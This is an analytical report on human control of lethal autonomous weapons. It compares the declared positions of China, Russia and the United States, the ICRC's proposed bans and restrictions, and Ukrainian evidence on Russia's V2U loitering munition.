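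Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call this an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. They also warn of a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of using such weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

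The Pentagon replies that commanders are already responsible. A commander is directly responsible for her own decision to launch. If she knew that children travelled to school on that road, or never bothered to ask, investigators can blame her without a new legal theory. The doctrine of command responsibility does not quite fit, because it covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone can't commit a crime. States are also responsible for what their armed forces do. The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore too strong as a general rule.

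The reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Declaring the commander responsible doesn't make her guilty, and punishing her for something she couldn't foresee would be unfair. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame. The worry with autonomous weapons is that such cases could become common, because each person involved knows only a small part of what leads to the strike. Article 36 proposes holding the commander accountable along with those who build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. That would help, but only if a state investigates them.

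### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Many critics would still object to letting a drone kill people even if it identified fighters better than any soldier, its behaviour was predictable, and a commander accepted full responsibility.

Some critics object to autonomous weapons because nobody considers the person who is killed. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and judgement, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A soldier who sees someone through a rifle sight can hesitate, or decide that a lawful shot isn't worth taking. On this view, people are owed at least the possibility of that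 hesitation, even if many soldiers would fire anyway.

Precision does not answer this argument, because the argument isn't about how many people die. A better reply is that soldiers have never consistently given this kind of consideration to the people they kill. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and the officers who ordered signature strikes often knew very little about the men they killed. It is hard to explain why killing someone with a shell shows them more respect than killing them with an autonomous drone. Critics can answer that the artillery crew at least decided to fire at that place and time, and that past indifference is a poor reason to automate it. This will probably not persuade someone who cares only about reducing deaths, and nothing in the evidence proves them wrong.

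Public opinion gives the claim some support. Article 36 cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and opposition was strongest among serving troops. But the survey is old, and some respondents may have worried more about malfunctions than about dignity.

### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Anews reported that the ICRC repeated these demands in November 2026, after the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

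The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban, under which states could not develop or use an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and also fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of the technology.

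This legal reasoning supports the ban better than the argument from dignity does. The ban would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though such a weapon kills the crew without anyone having considered them. If dignity were the only concern, the ban ought to cover that weapon too. The legal reasoning explains why it does not, because a tank is a military object whoever is in it, whereas a man with a rifle may surrender a second before the drone arrives.

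For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on area, duration and the scale of force, and would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, or, where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself. It could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC says this would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then goes back to carrying passengers.

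These rules largely answer the US objection that a fixed standard would deprive ships of their defences. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles at sea under a sailor's supervision. The swarm could hunt armoured vehicles in an empty desert, but not in a valley with a village.

The ICRC's limits would, however, put militaries at a real disadvantage. Fighters in many wars travel in ordinary pickup trucks, and an autonomous weapon could not attack these trucks even when a strike would be lawful. The ICRC sets no figures for area or duration, so states would still argue about how large an area or how long a period is too much. The ban on weapons that target people leaves much less room for argument.

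## China's declared position

China has backed some form of international ban on autonomous weapons since 2016, while the United States has opposed one. But China's proposed ban covers so few weapons that almost every military programme, including its own, could continue. Chinese officials also use different terms from the Pentagon, promising "human control", which their most detailed paper explains largely as the ability to stop a weapon.

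### A ban on use, 2016 to 2018

In its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and wrote that they could not make decisions about proportionality. It expected the weapons to make wars cheaper, and so easier to start. It did not think national legal reviews could solve these problems, because reviews vary from state to state and their findings bind nobody. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of the weapons, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

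In the same paper, China dismissed the two standards that Western governments and campaigners were arguing about. It called "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. The criticism was fair, but China did not supply a strict definition.

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites campaigners in the room who reported that the delegation stressed the ban was "limited to use only". Such a ban would let states develop, build and stockpile the weapons. The blinding-laser protocol similarly prohibits states from using or transferring the lasers but not from developing them.

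On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The proposed ban covered only use, so the contest did not contradict it.

A few days earlier, China had submitted a second position paper. According to Kania, it dropped the 2016 paper's support for a binding protocol and defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, though few weapons have all five. The delegation then still called for a ban. Quoting only the paper can therefore make China look more hostile to a treaty than it was, while quoting only the statement can make it look more committed.

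### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

In December 2021 China shifted its focus from defining autonomous weapons to regulating military AI in general. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that weapons must be under human control and that states must try "to ensure human suspension at any time". It also asks states to restrain their own research, train operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid using immature technology where the consequences could be serious.

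China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) put the two approaches together. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The unacceptable weapons have these features:

- **lethality**, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it;
- **autonomy**, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task";
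- **impossibility of termination**, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- **indiscriminate killing**, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- **evolution**, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The features are nearly the same as those in the 2018 paper, but China used them differently in 2022. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so a treaty on such weapons would not have covered it. In 2022, such a weapon could still count as an autonomous weapon and be regulated.

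China proposed a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only some of them would fall outside the ban. The wider category of unacceptable weapons is open to argument, because the preceding paragraph introduces the five features with the words "should include but not limited to". That could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon needs these five and perhaps more.

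Gerald Mako, in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), also concludes that a weapon must meet all the criteria, and finds that China kept to this threshold through the Geneva sessions of 2025. Seven European governments proposed a much simpler test in 2022. They wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Their test does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to learn.

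### A swarm under the Chinese test

Suppose a Chinese brigade sends the fifty drones from the earlier example into the valley to attack any armoured vehicle they find. An officer watches a map of their positions and can call them back. The drones are lethal because they carry explosives, but they have none of the other features, because the officer can intervene and stop them, they look for a particular type of target, and their software does not change in flight.

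The table shows what happens if the enemy jams the link and if the drones can also learn, with an ordinary anti-personnel mine for comparison.

| Feature | Recallable swarm | Swarm jammed from launch | Jammed swarm that learns | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention throughout | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No way to stop it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
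| Kills regardless of target | No | No | Not by design | Yes |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | Possibly | No |

The mine comes closer to being banned than either the recallable or the jammed swarm, and it falls outside the ban only because it cannot learn. If the jammed swarm's link worked for the first ten minutes, a lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover it either, because humans had not been absent for "the entire process".

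The requirement of indiscriminate killing is the main reason that few, if any, weapons would fall under the proposed ban. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful under the rule of distinction, so the ban would mostly repeat existing law. Armies also have little use for such a weapon, since it could attack its own side and nobody could call it off. The requirement about learning is hard to apply in advance, because engineers may discover that a weapon has exceeded their expectations only after it has done so. China acknowledged part of this problem by asking for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

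China's definition of an acceptable weapon is more demanding. Such a weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy", but it must always be under human control and comply with the law of war, and a human must be able to suspend it at any time. The recallable swarm could meet these conditions if its drones identify vehicles reliably enough, but the jammed swarm could not because nobody can suspend it.

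So the jammed swarm is neither acceptable nor covered by the proposed ban, although China offered the two categories to classify all autonomous weapons. Many of the weapons that worry campaigners also fit neither category. If China treated the definition of "acceptable" as binding, its rule would be stricter than the Pentagon's, which does not clearly require anyone to be able to recall a weapon. But the 2022 paper lets each country choose its own measures according to its "national situation", even though China had objected to national legal reviews in 2016 partly because they varied between countries.

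The paper also offers little on software that recommends targets. China wrote that autonomy in reconnaissance drones raises no humanitarian concerns because it is not part of the "killing chain", but two paragraphs later it listed observation as part of that chain. A drone that wrongly identifies a house as a headquarters may contribute more to a mistaken strike than the missile does, yet under China's reasoning the drone's autonomy seems to raise no humanitarian concerns.

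### What officials have promised since 2025

China's recent promises are broader than its proposed ban, but less precise. In an April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a "people-centered approach" with humans as "the final subject of responsibility". The State Council Information Office repeated the idea that November in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It wrote that relevant weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", and that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war.

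The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares this white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the greatest change is in the range of subjects. The new paper has a whole chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, expects China to be more proactive in these fields. Neither point shows that China will accept tighter limits on its own weapons.

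In the same chapter, the government promises not to join an AI arms race and then says that China "advances its military intelligence". Here "intelligence" refers to making the armed forces "intelligentised", which means building AI into how they fight, and not to spying. Li Chijiang, a Chinese arms-control official, used almost the same wording in this sense at a summit in Spain in February 2026, and UDN's *大陸代表：不與其他國家開展AI軍備競賽*, a Taiwanese news report, quotes him in Chinese. The government evidently sees no conflict between this and its promise to avoid an arms race, since it describes its own build-up as a response to national needs, as other countries do with theirs.

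Chinese officials criticised the United States more sharply in 2026. In March Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", which he said risked "technological runaway". He also objected to AI having too much influence on decisions in war, a worry that applies to recommendation software as well as weapons. Asked again about American military AI in September, he replied that weapons must always remain under human control, Sina Finance reported.

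Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, went further in May. According to *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, he opposed both the "development and use" of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. The 2018 proposal did not cover development. But Meng was answering a question at a conference, not proposing treaty text, and his statement depends on what counts as lacking human control. Under the 2022 paper's standard, a swarm that an officer can recall does not lack human control. He also said that humans must keep the final decision over weapon systems, which could mean approving each strike or only deciding to launch.

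Article 36's objection to the British promise of human control also applies to China's promises, because China doesn't say how much control it means. Mako writes that China has held to "meaningful human control" in Geneva, but China explicitly rejected that term in 2016. The documents are consistent with his more specific finding that China's position fits a human *on* the loop better than one who approves every attack.

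China has also made its support for a treaty conditional. In 2024 its diplomats said they would back a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. In a working paper for the CCW, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum and asked states to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs". The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block agreement on definitions and scope there. China has still been less openly opposed to negotiations than the United States and Russia, and was not among the five states that voted in October 2026 against a UN resolution calling for them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

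### What the military writes and what China builds

The People's Liberation Army's (PLA) own texts have a different emphasis from the statements of China's diplomats in Geneva, who do not write its doctrine. In October 2026 the armed forces' newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published an article on the development of intelligentised warfare. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. Engels was writing about tactics, not about machines that disobey orders, but the remark is a striking introduction to military AI given the Chinese government's promise that people will stay in charge of it.

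The 2011 edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms offers a more useful definition for comparison. According to Kania, it defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The recallable swarm meets that definition, though it has only one of the five features on the diplomats' list. The military therefore had a workable description of such weapons seven years before the diplomats proposed a much narrower one. Kania cautions that military thinking has changed since 2011.

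Most of the public evidence about what the PLA is building comes from foreign observers, who are often describing plans. *중국, 자국군 ‘지능화’하면서 美 AI 경고* (Yoon, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, reports that the PLA is putting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI into command systems, weapons and intelligence analysis. A draft list of major projects for 2026 to 2030 gives priority to uncrewed and intelligent warfare and to the rapid adoption of new technology. This shows that China wants the kinds of systems it criticises the Pentagon for using, but it does not show how much human judgement Chinese officers exercise when using them.

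For decades, Chinese forces have had at least one weapon that can find its own targets. China bought Harpy drones, which search for enemy radars, from Israel in the 1990s, and has since displayed a similar Chinese drone, the ASN-301. The proposed ban would not cover a weapon of this kind because it attacks only radars, but the weapon would still fail the test for an acceptable weapon if its operators could not recall it.

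The evidence on exports is weaker. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper had reason to draw attention to a rival's weapons, and manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. His statement is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies saw a market for autonomy, but not that their drones had killed anyone without an operator's decision.

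In a white paper published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China says it sells weapons only to sovereign states, asks for end-user certificates, and forbids buyers to transfer the weapons without its consent. These rules restrict who receives a drone, but they don't require the buyer to keep a person in control of it.

China does not appear to have published a counterpart to the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders can't tell who must approve an autonomous weapon or what that person must check. As a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of new weapons, but Mako finds that it reveals very little about these reviews. The Pentagon publishes its review procedure but also keeps the results secret.

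### Restraining rivals or keeping command

One explanation for China's position is that it wants to restrain its rivals while developing whatever it likes. Kania sets out the case for this reading. The PLA treats international law partly as a weapon, an approach it calls "legal warfare", and aims to restrict an adversary through law without accepting the same restrictions. Support for a ban could put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose voters may care more about the issue. A vague position would leave the PLA free to develop its own systems.

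China's record in nuclear arms control fits this explanation. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) finds that China has traditionally put developing military capabilities ahead of reassurance and risk reduction, and has maintained a high level of secrecy. Wu attributes this to China's position as the weaker nuclear power. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to AI, where the gap with the United States is smaller.

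China's proposed ban would restrain almost no one. It would not cover Phalanx, Replicator's drones or the swarm in the valley, and the Pentagon could sign it without cancelling a programme. The five features were therefore a poor way to disarm the United States by treaty. The proposal makes more sense as a way to earn credit for supporting a ban while giving up almost nothing. That would also explain why China did not propose a wider prohibition, which would have put its own weapons at risk.

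The other explanation is that China's leaders really worry about losing command of their weapons. The PLA serves the Communist Party, and its duties include protecting the Party's hold on power. Mao Zedong's rule that the Party commands the gun is still central to how the PLA describes itself. Kania notes that its command culture favours centralised control and that its leaders hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. She thinks they are unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. She also recalls a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Party; unintended behaviour by a drone would be a more serious embarrassment.

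This reading explains details that a purely cynical one does not. One would expect leaders who fear disobedience to worry about the "unauthorized actions" mentioned in the white paper, and about the weapons described in the 2022 paper that nobody can stop or that learn too much. Jiang indirectly lends this reading some support by describing real concern among Chinese strategists about how emerging technologies interact across different areas of conflict.

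But a party that fears disobedience could automate some of its officers' decisions rather than involve humans more. A machine can't defect or join a coup, and software written at headquarters may follow the leadership's wishes more closely than a young officer would. The party would still want to be able to switch the weapon off, but it might have little interest in keeping the judgement of people near the battlefield.

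The documents fit a combination of the two explanations better than either alone. China seems to care about keeping its weapons under control, and it has proposed a ban that would require it to give up nothing. Under either explanation, a Chinese commander has little reason to find out what else is near a target. Chinese papers do require compliance with the law of war, including the protection of civilians, but the control they describe in most detail is control over the machine. By that standard, a swarm that destroyed only the vehicles it was sent to find would have stayed under human control throughout, even if a school bus was beside them.

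## Russia's declared position

Russia agrees that people must control autonomous weapons and answer for their use, but it wants each state to define that control for itself. It has also opposed a treaty more openly than China. The Russian Federation (2021) told the CCW's group of experts that it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using these weapons. In a June 2026 paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) still called talks on restrictions premature because states had not agreed on basic terms, including "AI" itself.

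### Existing law and a narrow definition

Russia mainly argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper for the UN secretary-general, Russia noted that existing law forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks whatever the weapon, and that a person planning an operation must decide whether and how to use an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges Russia to check the legality of new weapons. Russia opposes a common procedure for these checks and stresses that the article doesn't prescribe one or require states to publish the results.

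Most critics agree that existing law applies but doubt that it gives clear enough answers, for example about how many strikes a commander may treat as a single attack. Russia partly conceded this in 2026, when it called a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law works in practice a "necessary precondition" for states to meet their obligations. If states still lack that understanding, existing law is not quite as sufficient as Russia claims.

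Russia also wants a definition that few weapons would meet. Its 2024 paper describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The words "other than ordnance" could exclude any drone that destroys itself on its target. The definition might also exclude a weapon if an officer had chosen its search area, since that could count as involvement.

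*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if an operator set the target's parameters. The swarm in the valley would therefore meet the draft's description but might not meet Russia's.

Russia is particularly concerned about how the talks treat weapons already in service. The Russian Federation (2018) wanted to separate existing highly automated systems from "future LAWS" and to discuss only the latter. In 2024 it argued that states should not single out existing systems for bans, because automation is what makes them accurate enough to comply with the law. That may be true of a gun that shoots down missiles, but it does not justify exempting every weapon that an army fields before the talks end.

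Russia also rejects dividing autonomous weapons into "good" and "bad". This conflicts with both China's "acceptable" and "unacceptable" categories and the ICRC's proposed bans. Russia wants a definition that engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists would all accept, that anticipates future technology, and that nobody could read as limiting progress. It says talks on restrictions should not begin until states agree on terms by consensus. Since Russia can withhold that consensus, this condition lets it postpone the talks indefinitely.

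### Control without an operator's approval

In its 2024 paper, Russia calls human control over the operation of autonomous weapons an important constraint. It says that states can achieve this control "by means other than direct control" and lists eight. Two limit the attack, one by type of target and the other by duration, area and scale. The other six are reliability, testing in real conditions, operation only by trained people, timely intervention and deactivation, control of the weapon's manufacture, and control of its disposal.

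Careful manufacture makes a weapon more likely to do what its user wants, and the ICRC also demands limits on targets and time. But Russia presents the items on its list as options and sets no minimum number. A state could choose reliable parts, good training and a two-hour limit, then say that humans controlled a swarm nobody could recall.

Russia's 2024 and 2025 papers both contain one seemingly stricter statement, that a weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or switch it off. Russia does not explain what an upper-level control system is. If the term includes software, one machine could supervise another and Russia would still call this human control. The 2026 paper omits the statement and mentions intervention only as a possible method, though it refers readers to the 2025 paper for Russia's principles.

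Russia says responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with the official who assigns its mission and orders its use. That official should understand how the weapon works and decide whether and how to use it. In 2025 Russia added that control rests on all the information available when a person decides to use force. A careless commander who had only an old report about a valley road could send a swarm there without looking for more recent information and still fit Russia's description.

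### The US and Russian standards compared

The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Russia's English texts are unofficial translations, so a single word may mean little, but their main phrases differ from the US wording, and Russia's other statements confirm the difference.

The US phrase "appropriate levels" corresponds roughly to Russia's statement that forms and methods of control "should remain at the discretion of States". Neither specifies how much human involvement is required. The US phrase at least implies that an official could choose the wrong amount for a given weapon and situation, whereas Russia's statement leaves the decision to states without suggesting any way to judge it.

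The US term "human judgment" refers to a person's decision, while most of Russia's eight means of "human control" concern the machine. The US clause applies to "the use of force", while Russia's applies to the weapon's "operation". A drone that flies reliably, stays in its area and switches itself off on time has operated under control in Russia's sense, but under the Pentagon's wording one could still ask whether anyone judged the strike itself.

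Russia and the United States object to many of the same proposed wordings on human control. Russia calls "meaningful human control" a political term with no basis in law, and in 2025 it also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement". At a CCW session that year, the United States objected that a similar phrase was new and not required by the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. But the US delegation also asked the group to specify measures that would help states apply the law to autonomous weapons.

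Russia goes further in rejecting words like "reliability" and "traceability", both among the Pentagon's AI principles. Its 2026 paper calls them subjective and non-legal, but also praises AI for its reliability and puts greater reliability first among the methods of human control. Russia apparently values reliability in a weapon but doesn't want an international standard for it.

The difference is largest in procedure, where the Pentagon imposes duties on its staff and Russia mostly describes options.

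| Subject | US directive | Russia's papers, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon must finish within the intended limits, break off or get further input | Limits are a possible form of control |
| Testing | Required, in realistic conditions | A possible form of control |
| Operators | The armed services must certify their training | Admitting only trained people is a possible form of control |
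| Legal review | Required for each weapon | Required by treaty, with the method left to each state |
| Senior approval | Three named officials, before development and again before fielding, for certain autonomous weapons | No approving official or stage named |

Because the US procedure is public, a legislator or journalist can ask whether a particular official approved a particular weapon. Russia's papers give outsiders no basis for a comparable question. This difference doesn't prove that US officials exercise better judgement.

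### The 2022 concept

Russia's closest counterpart to the US policy is the Defence Ministry's 2022 concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons that use AI. Russia named the concept in its 2025 paper but did not describe what it requires. According to Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the concept contains internal guidelines on human accountability for these weapons.

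In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) describes a ministry document released in March 2023, probably the same concept, as the only official public document to address AI across the military. He writes that it "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI, but that wording does not necessarily cover the choice of every target.

Russian defence officials were more definite in other statements that Bendett collected, saying that a human would stay in the loop and that the commander would always make the final decision. Some Russian military academics defended human control on practical grounds. They argued that a neural network learns from manuals and from what experts already know, so it may never produce the risky, inventive solution that an experienced officer finds under pressure. A lifetime's experience, they said, "does not fit into any computer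 program in principle". Their argument is that human judgement is a military advantage, and it would be weaker if the software became more inventive.

Other Russian writers forecast that people would come to monitor the battlefield, analyse decisions that robots had made, and watch as attack orders went out. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which resembles the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would replace human fighters because they act faster and more selectively. The Kremlin has since announced "wide use" of AI in its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, according to the state news agency TASS (*Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*). These statements resemble the Pentagon's own forecasts that people will monitor actions instead of initiating them, but they do not show that Russia has abandoned human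 approval.

### The evidence from Ukraine

The V2U, a loitering munition, is the best-documented candidate for a Russian weapon that selects its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) examined its hardware and published the components in June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" with AI. Russian forces were using it at the time on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine.

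Inside the V2U drone, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) found a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a compact processing module from the US company Nvidia. The drone had only one GPS module, which suggested that its designers expected Ukrainian jamming and did not rely on satellite navigation. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the drone presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. It also carries a laser rangefinder and a radio relay, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

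These parts could support a drone that recognises a vehicle and attacks it by itself, but they could equally support one that only navigates by itself, or one that shows an operator possible targets and waits. Many companies put Jetson modules in their drones, so finding one is weak evidence of who chooses the target. HUR also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. The drone's operator might have used that connection to watch the video and approve a strike, at least where there was coverage.

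Accounts of the same Ukrainian analysis vary in how confidently they describe what Russia's V2U drone can do. SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel components* says the drone can detect and recognise objects, with "automatic targeting possible". It gives a flight time of up to an hour and says Russia is believed to have used the drone since February 2025. An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* expects it to search as far as 60 km behind the front for vehicles that match stored images. Just Security says the V2U can "reportedly" perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

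HUR had the hardware, so its list of parts is credible. It also had an interest in portraying Russian weapons as alarming and showing that foreign components were reaching Russia. Its claim about target selection needs different evidence, such as the drone's software or the log of a strike the drone made without a working communications link. The published findings don't establish that a V2U has chosen a target in combat without a person's approval, or how often it would choose correctly.

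If the V2U works as HUR says, it is an autonomous weapon by the US definition and would need senior review in the US. Under Russia's definition, it might count only as ordnance. It might even be under human control in Russia's sense, because stored images limit what it attacks and its battery limits how long it flies.

Evidence on the Lancet, an older Russian loitering munition, is thinner. RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, judged the autonomy of Russian drones early in the war to be limited. Its examples included the KUB, made by the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA. Photographs of a KUB in Kyiv had prompted articles about a "killer robot", but a photograph can't show whether the drone or a person selected the target. Mako includes the Lancet among Russia's AI-assisted drones but writes that machine vision only helps them to navigate and recognise targets, and that a human commander makes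 the final decision.

HUR has also examined an upgraded Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's long-range Shahed drone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports another Jetson computer, improved video streaming and "potential AI capabilities". These parts, too, suggest what engineers could build. Video streaming is most useful when a person is watching the feed.

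Russia argues in Geneva that such technology protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. In response, Mako points to Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. In some of the worst attacks, operators had full control of their drones through fibre-optic cables and used it to hunt civilians. These attacks show that human control does not protect civilians when the operator intends to kill them. Mako also suggests that AI made matters worse, but the evidence for this is weaker, because casualties may have risen simply because Russia flew more drones.

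### Fear of other countries' rules

The Russian Federation suspects that "responsible" military AI is a way for leading countries to protect their advantage. In its 2026 paper, it asks who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. It predicts that those countries would keep "complete freedom of action" while restricting technology in "undesirable" countries. It objects especially to the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, where it says a narrow circle writes standards to impose on everyone else.

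Russia has reason to worry that new rules would put it at a disadvantage. Sanctions have hurt its technology industry, and many IT workers left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, as Bendett notes. Its V2U drone depends on a Chinese computer and a US processor, so tighter export rules could stop production. Even a rule that looks neutral, such as requiring extensive testing or explainable software, would be easier for a country with more money and engineers to meet. Russia also speaks for poorer states when it asks for equal access to the technology, although its own invasion prompted the sanctions against it.

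But this fear explains Russia's hostility to REAIM better than its opposition to a CCW treaty. Every party to the convention can take part in negotiating a treaty, and Russia could veto the text. A ban on certain weapons would also restrict the United States, which may have more to lose if it leads in the technology.

Critics conclude that Russia mainly wants to keep its freedom of action. It voted against the UN's October 2026 call for negotiations, then held up the CCW's November conference by objecting to observers, which campaigners suspected was an attempt to avoid criticism over Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia's papers are consistent with the critics' conclusion, since they would not require it to change any weapon it now uses. But the 2026 paper does propose talks on autonomy in the use of force and on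 AI that directly supports combat, and it accepts voluntary exchanges of information.

Russia also makes a moral case for autonomous weapons. In its 2024 and 2025 papers, it argues that they can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, his mental or physical state, and his "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Russia lists these attitudes only as a source of harm. They can lead a soldier to kill unlawfully out of hatred, but they can also make him hold his fire when he sees a child beside the target.

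## Has the US standard loosened?

Outsiders can follow changes in the US standard more easily than in China's or Russia's, because the Pentagon has published its directive. But the standard could have loosened in any of four ways: the binding text could have weakened, officials could be interpreting it more generously, they could be promising the public less, or the armed forces could have changed what they do in practice. People who say the United States is giving up human control and people who say nothing has changed are often talking about different items on this list.

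### Official wording since 2011

The central clause that the Department of Defense (2012) adopted did not change in the amendments of May 2017 or the full revision of January 2023. Officials have used many other phrases alongside it.

| Date | Source | Official phrase | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems | "retained under human control" | No, it was a forecast |
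| 2012 | First directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes, the whole department |
| 2016 | US statement in Geneva | "neither encourages nor prohibits" | No, it described the directive |
| 2018 | US paper in Geneva | "'appropriate' is a flexible term" | No, it explained the directive |
| 2020 | Pentagon AI principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes, as department policy, which the directive has applied to weapons since 2023 |
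| 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop'" | As policy, for decisions on nuclear weapons only |
| January 2023 | Revised directive | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes, the whole department |
| April 2026 | Joint targeting doctrine | "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" | No, it was a forecast |
| June 2026 | Memorandum 11 | "deliberate adoption" | Yes, it ordered Hegseth to update the directive |
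| June 2026 | Pentagon official, to Bloomberg | "a human is always in the loop" | No, it was a press statement |

The strongest promises about conventional weapons were not binding. The first row and the row for April 2026 are both forecasts, so comparing them doesn't establish that policy has moved from control to monitoring. The 2011 roadmap also anticipated gradually reducing human control, so the Pentagon's statements were already mixed at that time.

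In June 2026, on the day Bloomberg published its report on the targeting doctrine, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. His wording is close to the directive's, but "every targeting decision" goes further than the directive does.

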